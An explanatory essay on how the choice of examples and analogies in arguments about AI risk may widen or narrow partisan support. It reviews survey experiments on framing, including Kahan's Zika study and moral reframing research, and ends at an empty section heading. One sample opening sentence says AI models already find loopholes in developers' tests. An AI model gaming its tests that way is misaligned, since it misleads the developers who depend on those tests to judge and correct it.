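# How examples and analogies shape political reactions to arguments about AI risk

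## What does it mean for an example to broaden or narrow an audience?

Most people encounter arguments about the dangers of advanced AI through examples and analogies. An example is an instance of the danger. It may be a named incident, such as the death of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot, or a kind of harm, such as the loss of a job. An analogy compares AI with something else, such as nuclear weapons or a pandemic, so that people will judge AI in a similar way. Speakers have many examples and analogies to choose from, and their choice may affect who accepts the argument. In the United States, where most of the research comes from, the worry is that some choices win over Democrats and put off Republicans, or the reverse.

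### What people argue about AI

Misuse arguments are about people who use AI to do harm. Criminals use it for scams, blackmail and fake sexual images, hackers use it to find flaws in software, and developers worry that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Other arguments are about social harms, which can happen without anyone intending them. For example, employers replace workers, a hiring program marks down applicants of one race, and lonely users come to depend on a chatbot companion. Loss-of-control arguments are about the behaviour of the AI systems themselves.

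The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote to inform governments, divides AI risks slightly differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists loss of control under malfunctions, alongside everyday failures such as invented facts. The experts define loss of control as a situation where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The underlying concern is alignment, the worry that capable AI systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend and cannot correct. Existential risk is the most extreme category, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of human control over the future. An alignment failure can lead to such an outcome, but so might a person who used AI to build a pandemic virus.

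The evidence for these arguments is uneven, which is a large part of why the choice of examples matters. The same experts judge the evidence on AI-generated media and cyberattacks to be robust, while the case for risks from future systems rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on incident records up to August 2026, likewise lists misuse, damage to the information people rely on, and risks to critical systems as the more pronounced dangers so far. Someone warning about job loss or fraud can therefore point to cases, but someone warning about a permanent loss of control has to rely on smaller incidents, laboratory tests, other kinds of harm, or an analogy, because no such loss has happened.

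### One argument, four rewrites

A short version of the alignment argument might run like this: "Companies are building AI systems that may soon outdo people at most work. Nobody has a reliable way to make such a system keep to its makers' intentions, or to correct it when it doesn't. A company should have to show that it can control a system before releasing it." A speaker could open it with any of these sentences:

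- An example: "AI models already find loopholes in the tests that developers set them."
- An analogy: "We wouldn't let a company start a nuclear reactor before it had shown that it could shut the reactor down."
- A new frame: "The country's security shouldn't depend on machines that its own engineers can't correct."
- A party cue: "Republicans in Congress support this rule."

To frame an issue is to choose which aspect of it to emphasize. The sentence about security emphasizes national defence, where another speaker might emphasize the rights of parents or the power of large companies. Examples and analogies are both ways of framing. The loophole directs attention to testing, and the reactor directs it to shutdown. A party cue is information about which party or politician holds a position, and it gives the listener no reason to think AI is dangerous.

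Political scientists distinguish cues from arguments because people seem to respond to them differently. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) argues from a series of randomized trials that nearly everyone, whatever their party, moves a little in the direction of the information they receive. Cues can move people in opposite directions. Coppock notes that when survey respondents learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, support usually rises among Republicans and falls among Democrats. Baxter-King et al. (2025) found a similar contrast with messages about vaccine boosters. Some endorsements polarized people by party, and others backfired or did nothing. When information had an effect, it moved both parties by similar amounts.

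Real messages often blur the line between information and cues. Many topics, words and people have a political coding, meaning that people associate them with one political side. A story about a police algorithm that wrongly flags black suspects mentions no party, but many Americans may associate it with Democrats. If listeners treat the story as information, Coppock's results suggest that it should move both parties the same way. If they treat it as a cue, it could widen the gap between the parties. Only testing can show which happens for a given example.

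### How a survey experiment works

Researchers usually test an example's effect on its audience with a survey experiment, which randomly assigns respondents to different messages and compares their answers. The lecture notes for *QTM 385*, a university course on experimental methods, describe a very early one. In 1940 Hadley Cantril asked 3,000 Americans whether the United States should do more to help England and France. When the question ended there, 13% said yes. When it added the words "in their fight against Hitler", 22% said yes. Both versions asked about the same policy, so the added words account for the nine-point difference.

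Researchers need to assign the messages at random. If people chose their own message, those who picked the one about Hitler might already have favoured intervention. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, party, temperament and everything else, so a difference in their answers reflects the message plus some random noise. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of researchers who study politics with experiments, also explains that people may not answer accurately or honestly when asked whether a message changed their minds, which is why researchers don't simply ask them.

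A comparison is easiest to interpret when only one thing changes. Pew Research Center varied only the number of voters when it asked Americans about people voting despite being ineligible. The share calling this a major problem was 69% when the question mentioned 10,000 such voters and 41% when it mentioned one. Examples of AI harm are harder to vary this way. A message about a dead teenager and one about a biased algorithm differ in victim, severity, culprit and political associations, so an experiment can show which message did better without showing why.

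Survey experiments have other limits. Many respondents have heard about AI harms before the survey, and EGAP warns that a message can seem ineffective only because everyone, including the comparison group, has already absorbed it. Results also may not carry over to real life. In Brazil, Boas and colleagues gave voters information about corrupt incumbents both in a survey and in the field, and found very different effects. Even successful messages have modest effects. Coppock estimates that an op-ed or a video typically changes opinion by about five percentage points, and that between a third and a half of that change remains after ten days.

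### Measuring who moved

An average can hide a split, so the useful quantity is the group effect: the change a message causes within one group, measured against members of that group who did not see it. For Democrats,

group effect = mean support among Democrats who saw the message − mean support among Democrats who did not,

and likewise for Republicans. Polarization is a widening of the gap between groups. If Democrats start out ahead and stay ahead, the arithmetic is short:

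change in the gap = group effect for Democrats − group effect for Republicans.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the two parties are equally large, and a survey asks whether the government should make AI companies prove that they can control their systems.

| Invented data | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 60% | 50% | 55% | 10 points |
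| Message A | 74% | 46% | 60% | 28 points |
| Message B | 65% | 55% | 60% | 10 points |

Both messages raise average support by five points, so a campaigner who looked only at the average would miss how differently they affect the two parties. Message A raises support by 14 points among Democrats and lowers it by 4 among Republicans, which widens the gap between the parties by 18 points. Message B raises support by 5 points in each party, so the gap doesn't change.

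An example broadens the audience when it raises support in the group that was less convinced at the start without lowering support in the other, as Message B does. Message A narrows the audience, despite its higher average support, because it drives away some Republicans who would otherwise have agreed. That loss may be worth accepting in a referendum, but it is harder to justify when a law needs votes from both parties or has to survive a change of government.

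The gap in support between the parties is, by itself, a poor measure of whether an example broadens an audience. If Democrats started ten points more supportive than Republicans, a message that lowered Democratic support by ten points and left Republican support unchanged would close the gap without winning anyone over. An example can also broaden an audience and polarize it at the same time, if support rises in both parties but rises more in the one that was already more supportive.

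Coppock and two collaborators found a real case of this when they had people read an op-ed by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax. On a seven-point scale, the op-ed raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans in an online sample and by 0.54 points among Democrats. Republicans already liked the idea more, so the gap between the parties grew by 0.59 points. Coppock presents this as clear evidence of parallel persuasion, and he is right that both parties moved towards the tax, but the effect on Republicans was about twice as large. The op-ed identified Paul as a Republican, which may account for some of the difference, although Coppock thinks the argument was mostly responsible because Paul was contrasting his plan with those of Republican rivals.

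Differences between group effects are also hard to measure, because each effect has its own sampling error. In the online sample, the difference of 0.59 has a standard error of about 0.25, so it's probably real. Among the policy professionals who read the same op-ed, the effects were 0.52 and 0.29. That difference of 0.23 has a standard error of about 0.32 and could easily be due to chance.

The problem is worse for yes-or-no questions. Suppose half of each party sees a message in a survey of 1,000 Democrats and 1,000 Republicans, and about half of all respondents say yes. The margin of error is then roughly six points either way for the message's effect within each party, and roughly nine for the change in the gap between the parties. A typical message shifts answers by about five points, so a survey of this size can miss quite a lot of polarization. A finding of "no significant difference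 between the parties" is therefore weak evidence that an example is politically neutral.

The opposite mistake is also common. A researcher who compares effects by party, age, sex, religion and education will eventually find a difference that is due to chance. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* covers this problem, which is known as multiple comparisons. Differences that the researcher predicted deserve more trust.

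How much a group's opinion can change also depends on where it started. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, approval of President George W. Bush rose from 30% to 81% among Democrats and from 88% to 98% among Republicans. Coppock points out that the Democrats' change wasn't obviously more impressive, because Republicans had almost no room left to rise. Similarly, if nearly all Democrats already want AI regulation, an example may seem to work only on Republicans because Democrats' support has little room to grow.

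Campaigners often use a different tool, MaxDiff, in which respondents repeatedly pick the most and least compelling message from a small set. This ranks the messages relative to each other. It can't measure a message's effect on a group, because there is no comparison with people who saw no message, so even the top-ranked message might not change anyone's mind.

### The older advice to avoid political examples

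Writers on AI risk were giving advice about examples long before anyone ran such tests on AI. The best-known advice is in "Politics is the Mind-Killer", a 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI. He argues that humans evolved in conditions where being on the wrong side of a political argument could get a person killed, so people treat arguments as soldiers. Once they know which side they are on, he says, they back every argument for it and attack every argument against it, even if they are level-headed in their professional lives.

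Yudkowsky's main illustration is a textbook puzzle about how a computer should reason from rules that conflict. Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, so was Nixon a pacifist? The underlying problem has nothing to do with politics, and he asks what the example could achieve except to distract readers and make Republicans feel unwelcome in the field.

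*Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples*, a 2021 post that reprints Yudkowsky's original in full, divides the advice into three parts. People whose point isn't political should avoid needlessly political examples. People making a point about politics in general should use an old case that no longer stirs strong feelings (Yudkowsky suggests Louis XVI). People who need to discuss current politics should leave out digs at the other side as a whole. Many readers remembered only the original's title, and on LessWrong, the forum that hosts the post, the advice turned into a vague norm against discussing politics at all.

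The advice against "needlessly" political examples is harder to apply to AI risk. A logic teacher can replace Nixon with a penguin without weakening the lesson, but a speaker who wants a law on AI is making a political demand whatever the example. One commenter on the 2021 post observed that AI safety is itself a political matter. The advice still applies to the choice among examples, since a speaker can explain loss of control without using a case already associated with one party.

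Yudkowsky makes an argument but reports no test of it. He didn't compare readers who got the Nixon puzzle with readers who got a neutral one. Such a comparison could help distinguish his two complaints. If political examples distract everybody, the effect should shrink in both parties. If they make one side feel unwelcome, the effect should shrink or turn negative on that side only, and the gap between the parties should change.

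The legal scholar Dan Kahan proposes that people engage in identity-protective cognition, which means judging evidence by whether accepting it fits their group rather than by whether it is true. On this view, a new risk needn't divide anyone until somebody attaches it to a quarrel between groups. Kahan uses the term "culturally antagonistic meme" for an inflammatory argument that does this by tying a position on a risk to contempt for a rival group. Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2017) tested such memes in an experiment, reported in *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus*.

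## Can a link to a divisive issue split opinion on a new risk?

The Zika experiment grew out of a difference in how Americans reacted to two vaccines. In 2007 and 2008, legislators in dozens of states rejected proposals to require schoolgirls to be vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Supporters and opponents argued over whether the vaccine was safe and whether it would lead girls to have unprotected sex. A few years earlier, nearly every state had accepted federal advice to vaccinate all children against hepatitis B, which is also sexually transmitted and causes cancer. Adolescents received that vaccine too at the time, but there was no comparable fight. The national vaccination rate for hepatitis B stayed above 90% during the HPV debate.

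### Why so few risks divide people

According to the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, the HPV vaccine divided opinion partly because it raised the subject of teenage sex. The group considers this explanation incomplete, because opponents could have made the same complaint about the hepatitis B vaccine.

Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, put more weight on decisions by the HPV vaccine's manufacturer. Public health agencies had added the hepatitis B vaccine to the states' lists of required vaccines as a routine matter. Most parents first heard of it from their child's doctor and could see that parents like themselves were accepting it, whatever their party or religion. The HPV vaccine's manufacturer wanted to dominate the market before a rival's vaccine won approval, so it campaigned for state laws and sought fast-track approval of a version for girls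 and women only. People therefore learned about the vaccine from political news. Some commentators called it the "slut shot", some called Republicans morons for opposing it, and some accused the company of using teenage girls as lab rats.

This is a plausible history, but it compares only two cases, which differed in other ways too. Kahan's *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* adds some experimental evidence. People's views of the HPV vaccine split further when they saw signs that groups were fighting over it, even signs as slight as the appearance of the fictional advocates who argued each side. The vaccine was already controversial, though, so those experiments couldn't show how an uncontroversial risk becomes divisive.

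Most risks don't divide people politically. In *On the Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge and Extraordinary Science Ignorance*, Kahan complains that researchers study the few divisive issues and forget the rest. He reports a 2014 survey in which 1,800 Americans rated nine risks. Conservatives saw far less danger than liberals did in global warming, private gun ownership and fracking, where the correlation between being conservative and seeing a high risk was between −0.50 and −0.65. For the other six risks, which included nanotechnology, genetically modified food and artificial sweeteners, the correlation was close to zero, between −0.11 and 0.04.

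Activists had tried to stir up concern about some of those six. Environmental campaigners spent more than a decade warning about nanotechnology, which had a doomsday scenario, the "grey goo" that K. Eric Drexler popularized in a 1986 book. By Kahan's account, they had no success. Campaigners for labels on genetically modified food spent $25 million on referendums in three liberal states and lost all of them. A theory of how risks become divisive therefore also has to explain why most don't.

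### From feelings to badges

Kahan and colleagues build their theory from two older ideas in psychology. One is the affect heuristic, people's tendency to judge a risk by how they feel about its source. For example, people usually like or dislike nuclear power before they weigh its costs and benefits, and that feeling affects what they think of the costs, the benefits, the experts and the proposed rules.

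Cultural cognition is the tendency to form beliefs about risk that reflect and reinforce one's commitments to a group. It explains why feelings about a risk differ between groups. For example, people who consider gun ownership honourable find it uncomfortable to believe that guns are dangerous, and their friends may think less of them for saying so.

People don't fight over every risk, even though psychologists think these tendencies are common. The paper argues that this is because both tendencies normally produce agreement. Nobody can check most of the science they depend on, so people learn whom to trust by watching those around them. A group that regularly misled its members about medicine or food wouldn't last long. The people whom different groups trust therefore tend to endorse the same science, as happened with hepatitis B.

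Culturally antagonistic memes switch this process from consensus to conflict by making a position on a risk a sign of group membership. A person then has little to gain from being right. Their opinion of climate change, for example, has no noticeable effect on the climate, but they can lose friends if their group rejects it. Kahan and colleagues call believing what one's group believes "individually rational, if collectively disastrous". They also expect good reasoners to be the most divided, because such people are better at finding evidence for their group's view and explaining away evidence against it.

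An earlier study by the Cultural Cognition Project gives the idea some support. People read a message about childhood vaccines that used the familiar complaint about "anti-science" attitudes. They showed signs of splitting along the same lines as they do on climate change and marijuana legalization.

### Three stories about one virus

Zika offered a better test because it was new. The virus spreads mainly through mosquitoes, and in 2015 and 2016 doctors linked an epidemic in Brazil to babies born with abnormally small heads and brains. Five months of surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center had found no meaningful division over it in the United States, but advocates were already trying to link it to divisive issues. One opponent of immigration called Zika "the latest undocumented immigrant to hit our shores", and climate campaigners were presenting it as an early example of what a warmer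 world would bring.

The polling firm YouGov ran the experiment online with 2,400 American adults between 22 April and 11 May 2016. Each respondent read one of three news stories. All three contained the same true information about Zika and birth defects, along with the same official advice about sex, travel and pregnancy. They differed in their headlines and openings:

- The public health story had the headline "Public Impact of Zika Grows" and went straight to the health information.
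- The global warming story, "Global Warming Could Spread Zika, Group Warns", opened with a list of other dangers from warming, such as droughts and hurricanes. It quoted a spokesman for a Washington group called Save our Planet.
- The immigration story, "Influx of Immigrants Could Spread Zika, Group Warns", opened with a list of harms that it blamed on illegal immigrants, including crime and "crushing tax burdens". It quoted a spokesman for a group called Protect America's Borders.

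The researchers sorted people by worldview, using two scales based on the work of the anthropologist Mary Douglas. For each scale, respondents rate how strongly they agree with six statements. The hierarchy–egalitarianism scale is about whether society should have ranks and fixed roles. A hierarchical person would tend to agree that "society as a whole has become too soft and feminine", and an egalitarian that the country needs to reduce inequalities between rich and poor. The individualism–communitarianism scale is about how far the government may limit people's choices for the good of society.

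Crossing the scales gives four groups, and the study focused on two. Hierarchical individualists tend to worry about immigration and doubt the dangers of climate change, while egalitarian communitarians tend to do the reverse. The labels simplify, since the scales are continuous and many people score near the middle. They are also contested. Kahan describes his approach, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, as one of several competing ways to test claims about risk made by Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky.

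### Who became more worried, and who less

To measure concern, the researchers asked how much risk Zika posed to health in the United States and how worried respondents were that it would reach their own area. They combined the two answers into one score, on which zero is the average for the whole sample and one unit is a standard deviation. The journal has since corrected errors in the article. The corrected version gives these estimates for a typical member of each group, with a margin of error of about 0.12 either way:

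| Worldview | Public health story | Global warming story | Immigration story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | −0.20 | −0.49 | 0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 0.13 | −0.08 | 0.27 |
| Egalitarian individualist | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.17 |

The regression results show that hierarchical individualists became more worried about Zika when they read the immigration story, and egalitarian communitarians became less worried. *Framing by Political Advocacy Groups May Jeopardize Public Understanding of Zika*, a summary from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, where three of the four authors worked, reports the same pattern. One sentence in the article mistakenly attributes both the rise and the fall to the same group.

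The global warming story lowered concern about Zika among hierarchical individualists by 0.29 compared with the public health story, enough to move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 39th percentile. It also lowered concern among hierarchical communitarians, by 0.21. It did not change concern among egalitarian communitarians, who should have been most receptive to it, and it raised concern in none of the four groups.

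The immigration story, by contrast, raised concern among hierarchical individualists by about 0.36 and lowered it among egalitarian communitarians by about 0.30. These changes nearly cancelled out, so average concern in the whole sample was 0.07, compared with 0.02 for the public health story.

If polarization means a wider gap between groups, Kahan and colleagues are only partly right to describe both the global warming and immigration stories as polarizing. Under the public health story, which had no divisive link, egalitarian communitarians scored 0.45 higher in concern than hierarchical individualists. The global warming story widened that gap to about 0.75. The immigration story reversed the order of the two groups but narrowed the gap to about 0.21. However, it widened the gap between hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists from 0.20 to 0.44.

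The gap of 0.45 under the public health story also complicates the results. The researchers had chosen Zika because it wasn't supposed to divide people, yet these groups differed after reading only health information. The researchers had anticipated this possibility, because individualists and communitarians disagree about how much the government should do for public health. The experiment shows what the divisive links added, but everyone in it read some story about Zika, so it can't show whether the public health story created the gap or left an existing one in place.

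In an appendix, Kahan and colleagues put the widening under the global warming story at 2.2 times its standard error, just above the usual threshold of about two for statistical significance. The evidence on the immigration story is stronger. Even so, the stories and worldviews together account for only 5% of the variation in people's concern about Zika.

In the same appendix, Kahan and colleagues repeated the analysis with an ordinary left–right scale, which combined party with how liberal or conservative people called themselves. The immigration story still clearly changed the pattern, with an effect four times its standard error, but the global warming story produced no detectable split. They take this as a sign that worldviews are the better measure, and worldviews do predict their data better. For a campaigner who needs votes from both parties, though, the most important result is that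 only one of the two divisive links had a clear effect along political lines.

### Knowledge, false beliefs and policy

Respondents also judged statements about Zika, some true and some false. Those who had read either divisive story scored 0.12 standard deviations lower than those who had read the public health story, although the stories gave identical health information. The difference was still 0.10 without the two statements about whether global warming or illegal immigrants had brought Zika to the United States.

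The paper attributes this fall to identity-protective cognition, but the fall was about the same size whatever people's worldview. That fits just as well with Yudkowsky's simpler complaint that political examples distract everybody. A reader who is thinking about border policy may pay less attention to advice about condoms.

The findings on particular false beliefs fit identity-protective cognition better. The researchers picked out false statements that a worried person might be inclined to believe, such as that Zika was already spreading in Europe. They compared people given a story that made fear of Zika fit their group's outlook with people given a story that made it clash. Among those one standard deviation above average in science comprehension, the first set were 21 to 27 percentage points more likely to get three such statements wrong. Among people of average science comprehension,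 the difference was only 3 or 4 points, which could be chance.

One of the three was the claim that infected people always notice symptoms soon afterwards. Believing this is dangerous because it can falsely reassure people, even though the claim sounds alarming. A man without symptoms might assume that he can't infect his partner.

Kahan and colleagues consider this their most compelling evidence, because poor understanding can't explain why the scientifically literate made more of these mistakes when fear suited their side. The effects are large, but the statistical evidence for them is weaker than the percentages suggest. Allowing the effect of the stories to vary with both worldview and science comprehension raised the share of variation in these errors that the model explained from 31% to 32%. That improvement narrowly passed the usual test of significance.

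Neither divisive story changed overall support for measures against Zika, such as developing a vaccine and releasing genetically engineered mosquitoes. Hierarchical individualists supported these measures less than egalitarian communitarians did, but neither story widened the difference.

This is a problem for the theory. The affect heuristic implies that opinions about policy should follow feelings about the risk, and the authors had predicted this. They acknowledge the failure but think it should count for "not much", because respondents had heard months of ordinary health messages and already strongly favoured action, which left little variation for the stories to affect. They also expect that repeated exposure would eventually change policy opinions, although a single article did not.

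The first point is reasonable, since a measure that nearly everyone supports is unlikely to reveal much disagreement. The second is a guess that the experiment didn't test. Someone who wants a law passed should care more about this null result than Kahan and colleagues do. If a divisive link changes how worried people feel but not their support for action, it would be a much smaller political problem than the one the researchers describe.

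### One story, several changes

Besides the issue they linked to Zika, the two divisive stories differed from the public health story in having an advocacy group as the source and an angrier tone. Any of these differences could have affected people's opinions. Readers could infer a good deal about the group from the name "Protect America's Borders," so naming it may have worked much like a party cue.

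Many political scientists think that citizens save effort by copying advocates from their own side. If so, the results could be explained without a theory about memes or identity. Kahan and colleagues reply that the results don't reappear when left–right politics replaces worldviews, and that people who are merely saving effort should be the less sophisticated ones, whereas the false beliefs were most responsive among the scientifically literate.

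The authors say that neither reply settles the question. The first reply works only for global warming, because the left–right analysis did show an effect of the immigration story. The second concerns false beliefs, and they don't report whether science comprehension also strengthened the changes in concern.

Opinion could also split without any bias. If a reader thinks climate groups exaggerate, and such a group announces that warming will spread Zika, the reader has some reason to suspect that the threat from Zika is exaggerated too. The reader may be wrong about climate groups, but it is normal to discount a source one distrusts. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary one thing at a time. For instance, a public health agency could make the link to climate change in neutral language, and the advocacy group could give plain health advice without mentioning the climate.

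The experiment also didn't test an analogy. One story presented global warming as a cause of Zika's spread, the other presented immigration as a cause, and both surrounded the claim with grievances. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a climate group's warning about loss of control that opened with a list of the damage data centres do to the planet. The Zika results give little reason to expect an audience to split when a speaker compares an AI system with a nuclear reactor without attacking anybody.

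### Would it happen with AI?

One part of the theory applies easily to AI. As with climate change, an ordinary person's opinion about AI risk has almost no effect on the danger, but friends and colleagues may well care what that opinion is. So if a position on AI did come to signal which group a person belongs to, people would have the same incentive to adopt their group's position.

The result also depends on people's feelings about the risk being unsettled. Kahan and colleagues expect people to resist antagonistic memes once most groups already feel the same way about a risk, so they urge health officials to act early. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) concludes that AI "is not a polarized issue", although it notes some partisan differences. Opinion could still split, but feelings about AI may be more settled than feelings about Zika were in spring 2016.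 Many Americans have used a chatbot and can judge an alarming story about AI partly by their own experience.

Worldviews would have to matter for AI too, and some evidence suggests they do. *What governs attitudes towards AI*, a survey of 3,524 American adults, found that individualism and egalitarianism were important influences on attitudes to the use and governance of AI, as were a general dislike of risk and scepticism about technology. In *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (2026), Eric Dolan reports that beliefs about AI's economic effects tend to follow existing political divides in North America, and that politicians could exploit them. Both findings suggest that opinion on AI could split along existing divides, but they don't show that an example or analogy would cause the split.

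The link would also have to spread outside an experiment. The history of nanotechnology and genetically modified food is reassuring, because campaigners worked for years to make Americans afraid of both and failed. The HPV vaccine is a more worrying precedent, because people first heard of it through a partisan fight over legislation. The hepatitis B vaccine was introduced quietly through public health agencies, but advocates of AI safety often want new laws, so they can't count on doing the same. If most voters hear about AI risk from politicians who are attacking each other, careful examples may not keep the issue from dividing them.

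Finally, the pattern would have to hold beyond one experiment on one virus. In Coppock's trials, information usually moved both parties in the same direction, which is a reason to doubt that the pattern would hold routinely.

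## Do other experiments confirm that framing divides people?

Psychologists and political scientists have run many other experiments on whether framing divides people, mostly on climate change, with mixed results. Climate change is a hard test because Americans had taken sides on it long before these experiments began. A frame that wins over Republicans on climate change has to overcome loyalties that most people don't yet have about AI.

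### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

People sometimes doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed solution. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) proposed this as an explanation for Republicans' scepticism about climate science. "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem," Campbell said in Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014). On the paper's account, many Republicans object less to the idea of a warming planet than to the taxes and regulations usually proposed in response.

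Campbell and Kay ran four studies, with fewer than 200 people in each experiment. In one, participants read a forecast of how far global temperatures would rise this century, together with a proposed remedy. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast when the remedy was government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, and 55% accepted it when the remedy was free-market technology. Democrats' answers didn't depend on the remedy.

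In another of the studies, researchers looked for the same habit among liberals, using the example of "intruder violence", meaning attacks by criminals who break into people's homes. Liberals worried much more about this crime if they had read that gun control would reduce it than if they had read that gun control would make it worse, according to Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014).

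A difference of 33 percentage points is much larger than Coppock's typical five. The study had few participants, and even fewer Republicans, so the true effect could be much smaller. Readers may also have guessed the speaker's party from the remedy. A person who proposes a carbon tax sounds like a Democrat, so Republicans may have discounted the argument because they distrusted its source.

Still, solution aversion matters for warnings about AI because they usually come with a demand. If it applies to AI, a speaker who opens with a call for a new federal regulator could make some Republicans doubt the danger itself. Fewer of them might doubt it if the speaker talked about security standards or companies' legal liability instead.

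### Climate evidence with a technological fix

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015) tested a similar idea on a much larger sample in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*. They asked whether people would judge climate science more fairly if they associated it with a remedy that suited their values. Geoengineering is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air with machines or spraying clouds from ships to make them reflect more sunlight. The researchers expected geoengineering to appeal to hierarchical individualists, who tend to admire industry and doubt the dangers of climate change, because it presents human invention as the answer.

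About 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in England each read one of three news stories. In the anti-pollution story, scientists called for stricter limits on carbon emissions, and the pictures showed smokestacks and a "Save the climate" banner. In the geoengineering story, scientists from the same fictional academy called for investment in new technology instead. The control story was about a town that made property developers pay for traffic lights. Everyone then read the same scientific article, which the researchers had put together from two real ones. It warned that carbon dioxide would stay in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought. Participants rated how much they trusted the article.

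The regression results in their working paper, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, imply the following gaps in trust between a typical egalitarian communitarian and a typical hierarchical individualist, in standard deviations:

| News story | Both countries | United States | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights (control) | 1.4 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Anti-pollution | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
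| Geoengineering | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

The gap was clearly smaller after the geoengineering story than after the anti-pollution story, but not clearly smaller than after the control story about traffic lights. The researchers themselves call the levels of polarization after the geoengineering and control stories comparable, yet their abstract says that awareness of geoengineering helps to offset polarization over climate science. Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, disputes that the experiment achieved this, and he has a good case on the comparison with the control story. The experiment did find that a call for stricter emission limits, with matching pictures, made Americans more divided about the evidence.

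Kahan and colleagues reply that people in real life hear about climate science while others are arguing over what to do, not next to a story about traffic lights, so the useful comparison is between one proposal and another. That is a fair point for a campaigner who has to propose something.

Compared with the anti-pollution story, the geoengineering story raised trust in the article by 0.17 standard deviations among hierarchical individualists and lowered it by 0.20 among egalitarian communitarians. About half of the narrowing of the gap between the groups therefore came from lower trust among people who had been receptive to the evidence. The researchers welcome this because they wanted people to judge evidence with an open mind and weren't trying to persuade them. A campaigner who wants to broaden support for a policy would count it as a loss.

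The stories had much less effect on how dangerous people thought climate change was, and the gap between the worldview groups there didn't change significantly. Average concern was 0.13 standard deviations higher after the geoengineering story than after the control story, which is some evidence against the common fear that talk of a technological fix makes people complacent.

### Arguments in the audience's own moral terms

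A speaker can also present the same problem and remedy but change the moral reason for caring. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer call this moral reframing. It relies on moral foundations theory, which holds that people judge right and wrong by several concerns. Liberals tend to put the most weight on preventing harm and on fairness. Conservatives tend to give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and purity, which psychologists call the binding morals because they hold groups together.

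In a 2013 experiment by Feinberg and Willer, some people read a message asking them to care for the environment and protect natural habitats, while others read one asking them to keep it pure and to regard pollution as disgusting. Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023) report in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?* that conservatives who read about purity had greener attitudes, supported environmental laws more and believed in global warming more than those who read about care. Feinberg and Willer (2015) later suggested that advocates rarely use this technique because their own moral convictions make it hard for them to argue from anyone else's.

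Several other teams reported successes. A Turkish study repeated the purity result, and American researchers appealed to civic duty and narrowed the political gap in people's intentions to conserve. *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that videos about protecting one's family, community and nation worked on American conservatives, although the researchers couldn't tell whether the words or the pictures were responsible. Other results were more mixed. Hurst and Stern (2020) warned conservatives that buying foreign oil meant depending on regimes linked to terrorism. The warning raised their support for moving away from fossil fuels but had little effect on what they intended to do themselves.

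Kim and colleagues then ran a stricter test. They registered their predictions in advance and wrote three messages, about loyalty, authority and purity. In a pilot study, roughly two-thirds of readers identified the moral value behind each one. In the main study of 705 American adults, none of the three messages narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives more than an ordinary environmental message did, either in their intentions to conserve or in their willingness to receive more information.

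The studies may disagree partly because they used different comparisons. Feinberg and Willer compared a purity message with a care message. The purity message could have worked only about as well as a plain request, and still come out ahead because the care message put conservatives off or had no effect on them. Kim and colleagues compared moral reframing with an ordinary message, which is closer to what a speaker would say without any special strategy, and reframing did no better.

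The largest test had more favourable results. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of encouraging climate activism among 31,324 Americans. One message described national parks and monuments as sacred, said that warming was "spoiling" their purity, and asked participants to write about whether America's natural world should stay pure. It raised a measure of financial support, which combined real donations with promises to move money out of banks that fund fossil fuels, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. The increase among Republicans was 7 points, with a margin of error from 2 to 11. Most of the other messages had little effect on Republicans.

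This is good evidence that an appeal to purity can reach Republicans, but weaker evidence for the theory behind moral reframing, which is that such an appeal should work on conservatives in particular. The effect on Republicans was almost the same as on the whole sample. The message also praised America's "treasures" and included a writing exercise, so something other than purity may have caused the effect. The researchers looked at many combinations of message, outcome and party, which makes it more likely that the best result for Republicans was partly luck.

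A newer study casts doubt on the assumption that messages to conservatives must appeal to different moral values. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) asked people what they valued most before choosing a message for them. Across three experiments with 3,455 participants, most liberals and most conservatives chose care and compassion. Messages that matched a person's top value modestly raised concern about climate change and support for policy across the political spectrum. Messages based on a wrong guess about that value backfired among moderates and conservatives, so sending every Republican a message about purity would often risk the same result.

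### Large tests of ordinary climate messages

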